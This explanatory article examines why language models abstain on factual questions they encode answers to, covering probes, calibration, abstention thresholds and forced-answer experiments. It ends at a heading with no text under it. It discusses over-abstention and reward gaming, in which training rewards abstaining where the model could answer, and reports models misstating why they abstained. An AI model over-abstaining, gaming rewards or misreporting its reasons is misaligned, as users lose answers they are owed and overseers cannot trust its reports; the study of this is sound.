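# Why language models say "I don't know" to questions whose answers they encode

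## What does it mean to abstain on a question one can answer?

A large language model will sometimes reply "I don't know" or "unsure" to a factual question although the right answer is, in some sense, present in its computations. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's Llama-3-8B factual questions and told it to say "unsure" if it did not know. Each question followed two worked examples, one giving Beijing as the capital of China and the other giving "unsure" for the capital of a country that does not exist. On two of the questions printed in the paper, the model replied "unsure", and the second most probable word in that position was the right answer or a fragment of it.

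It is tempting to conclude that the model knew the answer and should have given it. Those are two conclusions, and neither follows directly from the rank of one word. To abstain, in the sense that matters here, is to give no answer and to put this down to lack of knowledge. (A model that declines to explain how to build a bomb is refusing, which is a different matter.) Having an answer and giving one can combine in four ways:

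| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **It has the answer** | Right answer | **Over-abstention, the case at issue** |
| **It lacks the answer** | Wrong answer, often a confident one | Appropriate abstention |

The lower left cell has received far more attention, usually under the name "hallucination". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models of 2024 and 2025 commonly fail to abstain, so language models are not overcautious in general. The same model can make both errors on different questions.

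The table treats having the answer as a yes-or-no matter, so a model that gets a question right on six tries out of ten fits neither row. We therefore need a number, the *correctness probability*, which is the chance that the model would be right if it answered a given question.

### Tokens, hidden states, probes and training

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 of them for Llama 3), given the text so far. The probability that the model writes a particular answer is the product of these output probabilities for each token in the answer. A decoding rule picks the token at each step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so repeated runs can give different replies.

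"Unsure" is a string of tokens like any other, and it competes with the candidate answers for probability. Suppose "unsure" has probability 0.5, the right answer has 0.3, and the wrong answers share the remaining 0.2. Greedy decoding will always output "unsure". If we block that reply and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, the right answer has 0.3 out of 0.5, or 60%. But the right answer could also rank second with a probability of only 0.02 if "unsure" had 0.95, so its rank alone tells us little about how probable it is.

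Output probabilities are *calibrated* when they match frequencies. For example, if a forecaster's probabilities are calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, pushes towards calibration. Later training may not preserve it. The 60% above is therefore the probability of a correct answer only if the model's probabilities are calibrated on questions of that kind.

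Between reading the text and computing output probabilities, the model passes everything through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers: the *hidden state*. Researchers with access to a model's internals can record these vectors and train a *probe* on them, a small classifier that reads off some property. The usual probe is linear. It multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a list of learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

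$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses probes of this form to read off whether each option in a multiple-choice question is the correct one. A successful probe shows that the information is there in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to extract. It does not show that the model uses it.

Two later kinds of training matter for abstention. In *fine-tuning*, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, which may include questions paired with the reply "I don't know". In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward replies more probable. The reply "I don't know" also gets a reward, whether or not anyone chose its value carefully.

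### Four meanings of "the model encodes the answer"

The strongest sense of "can answer" is *recovery*, which means that someone who does not already know the answer can get it from the model. They might rule out "unsure" as a reply and take the answer the model gives instead, or sample many replies and keep the most frequent one. An answer has not been recovered if it is among the model's hundred most probable tokens but only someone with an answer key could pick it out.

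*Ranking* is a weaker requirement. The model is given the right answer alongside wrong ones, and a score computed from the model must put the right one higher. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge as the share of right–wrong pairs that a score orders correctly. Good ranking does not guarantee recovery. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per question from each of three models and added the right answer by hand wherever it was missing. In 9% of the questions, a probe scored the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. Similarly, people can pick out a name from a list when they cannot recall it unaided.

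The implication also fails in the other direction. Greedy decoding picks one token at a time, so it can produce a right answer even when the model assigns a higher probability to the full token sequence of a wrong one.

A model may also encode *how likely it is to be right*. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the hidden state at the last token of a question, before the model had written anything. They averaged these vectors over the questions that the model went on to answer correctly, averaged them again over the ones it got wrong, and took the difference:

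$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

A new question's position along this *correctness direction*, its score, predicted whether the model would answer correctly. The direction was derived from trivia questions, and it carried over to questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. When models replied "I don't know" without being instructed to, those replies correlated strongly with the score. The score carries information about the question but doesn't contain the answer, and both low and high scores are part of the signal. Being able to answer doesn't guarantee such a signal, as the trivia direction was nearly useless for predicting success on grade-school math word problems.

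Ranking is easy to confuse with this correctness signal, partly because the two are described in overlapping terms. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also computes a difference of averages, from fifty labelled examples, but uses its "correctness direction" to choose among candidate answers, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use theirs to sort questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trains a separate probe for each task. Its correctness probe maps one answer to a probability of being correct, while its ranking probe scores only the difference between two answers, $w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$. The ranking probe will place one answer above the other even when both are wrong, so a score that orders candidates perfectly may not show whether the best of them is good enough to give.

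Lastly, a model may encode *answerability*, which is whether a question has a knowable answer. No one can know what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, whereas Adam Kalai's birthday is knowable, though DeepSeek-V3 had not learned it. A signal that separates these two questions does not help predict which knowable facts a model will get right.

Models' explanations of their abstentions are a poor guide to whether they could have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions on which models had abstained when the prompt offered an "Unknown" option. When asked why, the models gave unanswerability as the reason for 94.6% to 100% of these abstentions. When the option was removed, the same models answered about 66% of these questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

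### The abstention threshold

Is 66% good enough to answer? That depends on what a wrong answer costs. Let a right answer earn +1, a wrong answer −λ, and an abstention $a$, which may be zero. A model with correctness probability $p$ that answers can expect to score

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-\lambda) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

and a model that abstains gets $a$ for certain. Answering is the better choice when $p(1+\lambda) - \lambda > a$, that is, when

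$$p > \frac{\lambda + a}{1 + \lambda}$$

The right-hand side is the *abstention threshold*. Some values:

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Score for abstaining (a) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The top row is plain accuracy, which most tests of language models use for scoring. Under this rule, a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. The third and last rows have the same threshold because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, penalizing errors and giving partial credit for abstaining create the same incentive once the scores are rescaled.

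Abstaining can be the right choice even when a model encodes the answer. Suppose λ = 3 and $a$ = 0, and a model is right 60% of the time on some type of question. If it answers a hundred such questions, it earns 60 points and loses 3 × 40 = 120, for a total of −60. Abstaining on all of them scores zero, so the model should abstain, even though blocking the abstention would usually recover the right answer. At 80% accuracy, answering scores 80 − 60 = +20, so the model should answer.

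The rule is much older than language models. It is called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines for recognising printed characters; *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites his papers of 1957 and 1970. In the usual notation, an error has loss 1 and an abstention has loss $c$. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for any number of possible answers as abstaining when the most probable answer has probability at most $1 - c$. Setting $c = (1-a)/(1+\lambda)$ gives the formula above.

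A rough internal signal of its own correctness would be enough for a model to follow Chow's rule on most questions. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With a threshold of 0.8, a system that cannot tell 0.88 from 0.96 still acts correctly in both cases. Mistakes should concentrate near the threshold.

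Models can answer far too often or abstain far too often. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, all four scored worse than a program that always abstains, because they answered too often.

Over-abstention means abstaining on a question when the probability of answering correctly is above the scoring rule's threshold. Often there is no such rule. The prompt in the opening example told the model to say "unsure" if it did not know, but specified no penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidance only ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Every threshold between 0 and 1 is compatible with that ranking. The models that got 66% right when the "Unknown" option was removed were, on average, over-abstaining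 if the threshold was 0.5 and abstaining appropriately if it was 0.75.

### Three explanations

One possible reason a model abstains on questions it can answer is a *miscalibrated policy*, in which the model has a usable signal of how likely it is to be correct but stops answering at the wrong level of that signal. If so, abstention should closely follow internal confidence, the lost answers should cluster just above the proper threshold, and moving the model's cut-off should recover them without teaching it any new facts. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measures this cut-off by fitting a curve to a model's choices and finding the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. If that point were 0.9 on a calibrated scale, under a rule that calls for 0.75, the model would be over-abstaining on most questions with confidence between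 those two values.

A second candidate is *reward gaming*, in which training rewarded abstention in a way its designer did not intend, and the model learned to earn reward by abstaining where it could have answered. This predicts that over-abstention appears or grows with reward training, varies with the reward for abstaining, and extends to questions where the model's chance of answering correctly is far above the intended threshold. The last prediction is the most useful test, because a well-behaved model also abstains more when errors are penalized more. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that models trained under penalties abstain on some problems that models trained under lower penalties often solve. But with a penalty of 10 and no credit for abstaining, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, so a model that solves a problem four times in five is right to abstain.

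The remaining possibility is that the gap between what a model encodes and what it answers is largely an *artifact of measurement*. If so, the gap should shrink when researchers require a complete answer, correct for lucky guesses, or reword the prompt that offers "unsure" as an option. For example, the matching rule of Tao and colleagues accepts any token that shares three consecutive letters with the right answer, so "Mar" would count as correct for Maryland even if the model was about to write "Martinique". Lucky guesses can also raise scores, since a model choosing between two options will score 66% if it can answer 32% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest.

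## How can one tell what a model knows apart from what it says?

Finding "Mar" among a model's most probable next tokens does not show that the model has the answer "Maryland". A stricter test scores complete answers, once from the model's output probabilities and once from its hidden states. If the hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones better than the output probabilities do, the model encodes something that its outputs don't express. Gekhman and colleagues ran this test in 2025, and their result depends heavily on how they defined knowledge.

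### Knowledge as correct ranking

Suppose we have a question $q$, a set $A$ of right answers and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones. Different wordings of the same name, such as "NYC" and "New York City", count as separate right answers. A scoring function $S$ uses the model to give each answer a number. Written as a formula, the model's knowledge according to $S$ (the share of right–wrong pairs in the right order) is

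$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\,\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as 0. Random scores would give a $K$ of about 0.5. The full definition averages $K_q$ over every way of phrasing the question, but the experiments used a single phrasing because they already required a lot of computation.

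A second measure, $K^*$, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. One mislabelled answer can change it from 1 to 0.

A model's $K$ depends on the scoring function. *External* functions may use only the model's output probabilities, while *internal* ones may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average $K$ than every external function, by a statistically significant margin.

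Gekhman and colleagues compared one internal function with three external ones. They describe the gap they found as a lower bound because a better internal function would widen it. The gap could also be smaller than they found, because nobody can test every external function and a better one would narrow it.

### Four scores for one question

The simplest external score is the probability that the model writes the answer, $P(a|q)$. This score penalizes long answers, since each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. The second score corrects for length by taking the $n$-th root of $P(a|q)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer.

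Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the third score, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model reads a question with a proposed answer and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it assigns to "(A)". The score counts as external because it comes from output probabilities, although it requires asking the model a second question.

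Kadavath and colleagues tried this on models of up to 52 billion parameters. The models found it harder to judge their own answers than answers written by people. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically close to 50%, and adding examples helped mainly by improving calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. Answers with P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general. This difference grew with model size, which suggests that as models grow, they improve faster at checking answers than at giving them. Poor calibration doesn't affect $K$, which depends only on the order of the scores.

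The fourth score, the internal one, is the output of a linear probe. Gekhman and colleagues illustrate all four scores by asking Google's Gemma-2-9B "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, and the right answer is Volvo Buses, or simply Volvo. But BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate | Right? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
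| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8 = 0.375** | **2/8 = 0.25** | **5/8 = 0.625** | **8/8 = 1** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By answer probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so the right answer ranks higher in three of the eight pairs. Correcting for length makes the result slightly worse, because "BMW Group" moves just ahead of "Volvo".

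P(True) moves "Volvo Buses" from last place to a tie with "BMW Group" at the top. The tie doesn't count, so "Volvo Buses" outranks three of the four wrong answers and "Volvo" outranks two. Only the probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones. On its own, the model would usually have answered "BMW", and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 tries.

Even here, the probe gives its best candidate a score of only 0.465. If that were a calibrated probability, a model with an abstention threshold of 0.5 would be right to abstain, even though $K$ is 1. The score probably isn't calibrated, since half the answers in the probe's training data were right, whereas most of the answers the models sampled were wrong. We can't use $K$ to check, because dividing every score by ten would leave $K$ unchanged.

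### Training a probe to compare answers

To get the internal score, Gekhman and colleagues had the model read a question followed by a candidate answer, and trained the probe to predict from the resulting hidden state whether the answer was right. The training set had 2,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They trained one probe per layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions.

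The choice of training questions affects what a probe learns. If a probe is trained on a model's answers to many questions, each labelled right or wrong, most of the right answers will be to questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones to questions it doesn't. The probe could then do well by detecting whether the model knows the answer at all, much like the correctness direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. This would not help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

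Gekhman and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. For the wrong answers, they sampled 200 more answers at a high *temperature*, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely, and picked an incorrect one. Since the right and wrong answers both came from questions the model presumably knew, the probe had to learn what distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. They did not check whether the obvious method would have produced a worse probe.

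A signal about the question can instead help decide whether to answer at all. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions and trained the model to predict, before proposing an answer, what share were right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". Given one new trivia question that the model usually answers correctly and one that it doesn't, P(IK) is higher for the first about 86% of the time. On a story-completion task, the same predictor scored only 61%, where 50% is chance.

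P(IK) can also be high without anything we would normally call knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random. A predictor of this kind may also learn how hard a question is for any model, rather than what one particular model knows. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this by comparing classifiers trained on a model's own hidden states with classifiers trained on another model's. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5%, and on mathematics they gave none.

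The probe could also have learned facts from its training data and used those to judge the test answers. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues kept the people, companies and works in the training questions out of the test questions. They also trained classifiers on the words of the questions and answers, without the model's hidden states. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these classifiers scored about 50%, while the probe scored 64%. So the hidden states contain information about correctness that the words alone don't provide, but 64% is too low for the probe to judge a single answer reliably.

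### How large the gap is

Gekhman and colleagues asked about someone's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or who wrote a work, because such questions have one clear answer that is hard to guess. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. For each question, the model generated one answer by greedy decoding in addition to the 1,000 sampled ones. The researchers had to add the reference answer by hand for 64% of the questions.

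Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, then judged whether each answer matched the reference. The researchers labelled 1,080 of these comparisons themselves and estimated that its judgments were over 99% accurate. That figure slightly overstates its ability, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1 and most were easy to reject. But the usual shortcut of requiring an exact match would have been far worse, because it would have missed at least 60% of the right answers.

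The probe gave a higher average $K$ than the best external score for all twelve combinations of three models and four types of question. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher, so if the best external score had a $K$ of 0.5, the probe would have 0.7. The gap was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma.

P(True) was the best external score every time, and Llama's gap is small because its P(True) was nearly as good as the probe. For that model, asking it to check an answer reveals most of the knowledge that seemed hidden. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a 0.6-billion-parameter model answered "yes" every time it was asked to check an answer, though its output probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones.

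Why the models differ so much is unclear. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining may concentrate probability on one answer and leave other plausible answers with almost none. Kadavath and colleagues had seen something similar in models trained by reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless. These models looked badly miscalibrated, and raising the temperature to 2.5, which spreads probability more evenly, largely fixed it. Changing the temperature does not alter the order of the candidate tokens at any step. Concentration that a temperature change can reverse could therefore explain why a model rarely samples some right answers, but not, on its own, why a wrong token ranks first.

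These experiments were not designed to study abstention. The prompt for Llama and Mistral allowed the reply "None" if the model could not answer "for any reason", but then instructed it to do its best to find the answer. The prompt for Gemma did not offer a way to decline. When these models encoded an answer but failed to express it, they generally gave a false one. The judge's instructions also told it to mark any reply that did not name the right kind of thing as incorrect, so "None" would have counted as a wrong answer.

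### Recognising an answer and producing one

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. These include the 9% of questions, mentioned in the introduction, on which the probe still ranked the right answer first. Counting only those where the model's output probability for the right answer was also below 0.01 lowers the 9% to 7.2%.

Even if a model encodes the answer to one of these questions, it should abstain under almost any scoring rule that penalizes errors, because its chance of answering correctly is tiny. If none of 1,000 independent samples is right, we can be 95% confident that this chance is below about 0.3%. So by the definition used here, abstaining in the most striking cases of hidden knowledge is not over-abstention, unless someone finds a better way to get the answer out of the model.

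One way to try is to sample many answers and let the probe choose. Gekhman and colleagues did this with the 1,000 samples, and then repeated it with the right answer added wherever it was missing. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Model | Relative gap in *K* | Greedy decoding | Chosen by probe | Chosen by probe, right answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 22.1 | 25.4 | 34.5 |
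| Mistral-7B | 48% | 18.8 | 22.0 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57% | 22.7 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| **Average** | **40%** | **21.2** | **23.7** | **32.0** |

Letting the probe choose the answer improved accuracy over greedy decoding by only 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%. Taking the most probable of the sampled answers already gave 22.3% accuracy. Supplying the right answer raised the relative gain to 52%, but that requires an answer key, so it measures recognition. The 12% gain is closer to what a user could recover, though it required 1,000 samples per question.

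A perfect judge, one that always picked a right answer if the samples contained one, would have reached 44.3%, much higher than the probe. Gekhman and colleagues think that many of the right answers the probe missed may have been lucky guesses, which would explain why it did not pick them.

Why does such a large gap in $K$ buy so little accuracy? Let $p$ be the chance that one sampled answer is right, and suppose we draw $n$ answers and take the one with the highest score. If we treat the comparisons between answers as independent, the chance of ending up with a right answer is

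$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}\Big[1-\big(1-K^{\,n-i}\big)^{i}\Big]$$

The first part is the chance that exactly $i$ of the $n$ answers are right. The square bracket is the chance that at least one of those $i$ outranks all the wrong ones. If $p$ is zero, only the $i = 0$ term remains, and its bracket is zero, so the method fails however high $K$ is. Even when the sample contains a right answer, it has to outrank every wrong one. With $K = 0.9$, a single right answer among nine wrong ones ranks first with probability $0.9^9$, or about 39%.

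Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ and gained the least from the probe. This can happen because $K$ depends on how well every wording of the right answer is ranked, while choosing a right answer needs only one of them in first place. For example, two right answers and three wrong ones make six right-wrong pairs. The order right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right gets three pairs in order, and the order wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong gets four. The second order has the higher $K$, but it would give the user a wrong answer because a wrong answer is ranked first.

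### Larger models

Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters are small by current standards. Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, sampling 200 answers per question to save computing time, and found an average gap of 12.5%. Llama, with a quarter of the parameters, had a similar gap, so it remains unclear whether scale by itself closes it.

Outside researchers cannot run this test on the leading commercial models because they have no access to the hidden states. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining both encoding and knowing in terms of a model's answers. It tests 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the paper's terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it can supply that fact when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, either by continuing the text or by answering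 a question placed at the end. It *knows* the fact if it can also answer four questions without that text. Two of these ask for the item that comes later in the original passage (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two ask in reverse (who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right.

The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts but did not know 26–34% of them when answering directly. Some of that difference probably comes from the definitions, since a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would pass all four for only 72% of facts.

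But the definitions can't explain the pattern of failures. Gemini-3-Pro was only 5 percentage points less likely to encode facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages than facts from popular ones, but among the facts it encoded, it was 21 points less likely to know the rare ones. GPT-5 passed 83% of direct questions about facts it encoded and 74% of reverse ones. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models. So the difference between recognising an answer and producing it persists in much larger models, and one can see it without a probe.

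Letting models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which developers call *thinking*, closed much of the gap between what they encoded and what they could recall. In models built for it, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that they did not encode. The facts were simple and required no chain of deductions. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes the benefit to two mechanisms: the extra tokens allow more computation regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. A model's probability of answering a question correctly therefore depends on whether it is allowed to think first, and so does whether it was right to abstain.

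Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals may often be accessible with the right prompt. Gekhman and colleagues' 1,000 failed attempts at a single prompt invite a less hopeful reading, but their data are compatible with both, since they did not vary the wording of their questions. This suggestion has not been tested on abstentions. Calderon and colleagues asked only for answers, and their grades leave out replies that made no attempt. They counted those replies among the fewer than 5% of responses that their grader could not mark as simply right or wrong.

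## How often does an abstaining model have the right answer?

We can test whether a model could have answered a question it abstained on by preventing it from abstaining and seeing what it writes instead. Tao and colleagues did this with nine open models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B's second attempt seems to have been right less than 8% of the time. But they also report that the right answer is among the model's candidates for about 90% of questions. The two figures differ mostly because they count different things as an answer.

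### Taking "unsure" away

The questions came from DBpedia (a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia), the film database IMDb and the book site Goodreads. Each set has three parts, based on how often the people, places or works appear, and the most popular part covers the top 10%. The prompt was the one from the introduction, which allows the reply "unsure".

When a model replied "unsure", Tao and colleagues proceeded as follows:

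1. They listed the most probable tokens at the position where the answer begins.
2. They struck out every token that starts with "uns", is empty, has fewer than three characters, or is a stop word such as "the".
3. They took the most probable token left and added it to the end of the prompt, as if the model had already written it.
4. They let the model continue from there and scored the result.

Suppose the most probable tokens are "uns", "The" and "Mar". The filter removes the first two, so the model continues from "Mar". It might write "Maryland" or "Martinique", and this time the whole answer has to be right.

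These are the accuracies on the most popular DBpedia entities, as percentages of all questions:

| Model | "Unsure" allowed | "Unsure" filtered out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 8.4 | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 16.0 | 18.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.8 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.2 | 23.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 15.6 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.9 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
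| Qwen2-72B | 17.3 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5 | 16.7 | 0.2 |

Every model scored higher without the "unsure" option, and Llama-3-70B more than doubled its score. It had the highest accuracy of the nine models when "unsure" was removed, but with the option available it scored barely higher than the 8-billion-parameter version and lower than its predecessor, Llama-2-70B. A ranking based on the first column would therefore reflect how readily each model abstains as much as what it knows.

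The gains are shares of all questions, but we want the share of abstentions that hid a right answer. Tao and colleagues report that more than half of Llama-3-8B's replies were "uninformative", a category that includes "unsure", blank replies and repeated strings. If filtering turned 3.8 of every 100 replies from uninformative to right, it produced a right answer for fewer than 7.6% of the uninformative replies, because there were more than 50 of them. The share must also be above 4%, because 9.8 of every 100 replies were already right, so at most 90.2 could have been uninformative.

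The rate could be higher for "unsure" replies alone, up to 15% if they made up only half of the uninformative replies and accounted for all the gains. The filter also makes some answers hard to reach, such as "The Hague", which begins with a stop word, and many numbers, which begin with a token of one or two digits. Because the procedure tries only one continuation, it may miss answers that a different prompt would bring out.

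Most of the forced answers must have been wrong. Per 100 questions, Llama-3-8B gave 3.8 more right answers and may have given 46 or more extra wrong ones, depending on how many of the second attempts produced an answer. Tao and colleagues don't count the new errors, so their data don't support their suggestion that such methods could recover knowledge "without compromising model reliability." They do describe the filter as a tool for analysis, not for deployment. If each wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, Llama-3-8B would have scored much higher by keeping its abstentions.

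### Why the other measure gives 90%

The 90% comes from a measure called *Hits@k*. For each question, it checks whether any of the $k$ most probable first tokens matches the right answer:

$$\text{Hits@}k = \frac{\text{questions with a match among the top } k \text{ tokens}}{\text{all questions}}$$

On the popular DBpedia questions, Llama-3-8B scores 48.3% for $k = 5$, 61.3% for $k = 10$ and 90.5% for $k = 100$. (The paper's text gives 57.9% for $k = 5$, which may come from the wrong row of its table, where Llama-3-70B has 57.8%.) Tao and colleagues conclude that models retain far more knowledge than their answers show.

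But the matching rule needs only three shared letters, so taken literally it would count "uns", the beginning of "unsure", as a match for "Munster". With 100 tokens to choose from, accidents of this kind add up quickly. If each token had a 2% chance of matching by accident, and the tokens were independent, the chance of at least one accidental match would be

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

The 2% is only an illustration, and real tokens are not independent. The same assumption gives about 10% for $k = 5$, well below the measured 48.3%, so accidental matches at that rate would not explain the whole score. Tao and colleagues do not estimate the accidental rate. Comparing the top 100 tokens for each question with the answer to a different question of the same type could provide an estimate.

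Several of their results suggest that the rate is high. Qwen2-1.5B answers 1.2% of the popular DBpedia questions correctly, or 2.4% with the filter, yet its Hits@100 is 75.3%. On questions about popular books, Llama-3-8B scores 67.8%, while Llama-3-70B scores only 44.2%. It seems unlikely that the smaller model encodes that much more about books.

An entity's popularity barely affects Hits@k either. From the most to the least popular DBpedia entities, Llama-3-8B's ordinary accuracy falls from 9.8% to 5.1%, while its Hits@100 falls only from 90.5% to 87.1%. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that models store obscure facts but struggle to express them. Accidental matches would produce the same pattern, because they don't depend on whether the model ever learned the fact. Tao and colleagues also argue that Hits@k must capture something real because it ranks models differently from accuracy,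 but a measure full of accidental matches would do that too.

Even without chance hits, a high Hits@100 would not amount to recovering the answer, because finding the right token among the 100 requires an answer key. The filter comes much closer because it has to select a token without one.

### Keeping the accounts

A forced-answer test should measure the model's accuracy on the questions where it abstained and on those it answered. It should also measure how many right answers are lucky guesses and how many wrong answers the model gives when forced. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure that provides most of these measurements. They first let a model answer or decline, then rerun the questions it declined using a prompt with ten worked examples, all with answers, and an instruction never to decline. If the model declines anyway,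 they count the reply as wrong.

Let $c$ be the share of all questions that the model gets right when it may abstain, $r$ the share on which it abstains, and $A$ its accuracy when it must answer everything. Then

$$\text{accuracy on answered questions} = \frac{c}{1-r}, \qquad \text{accuracy on abstained questions} = \frac{A-c}{r}$$

We used the second formula for Llama-3-8B. It is exact if the model gives the same answers to the other questions in both runs. Those answers may differ if the two prompts differ in more than whether they allow abstention. Pan and colleagues checked this on questions that a model answered under two different prompts, and its answers were either both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time.

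Comparing the two accuracies shows whether the model abstains on the questions it is more likely to get wrong. If they are equal, its choices are no better than random. Pan and colleagues measure this with a *Refusal Index*, which estimates the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if both probabilities rank the questions in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, sixteen models scored between 0.12 (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and 0.52 (Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku).

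The index does not show whether a model abstains too often. Claude 3.5 Haiku tied for the highest score while declining 93% of the questions. It may have separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't fairly well, but set its cut-off for answering too high. Or the cut-off may have been appropriate because it knew very few of the answers. To tell which, we would need to know how accurate it would have been on the questions it declined and how harmful an error would be.

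### Lucky guesses in newer models

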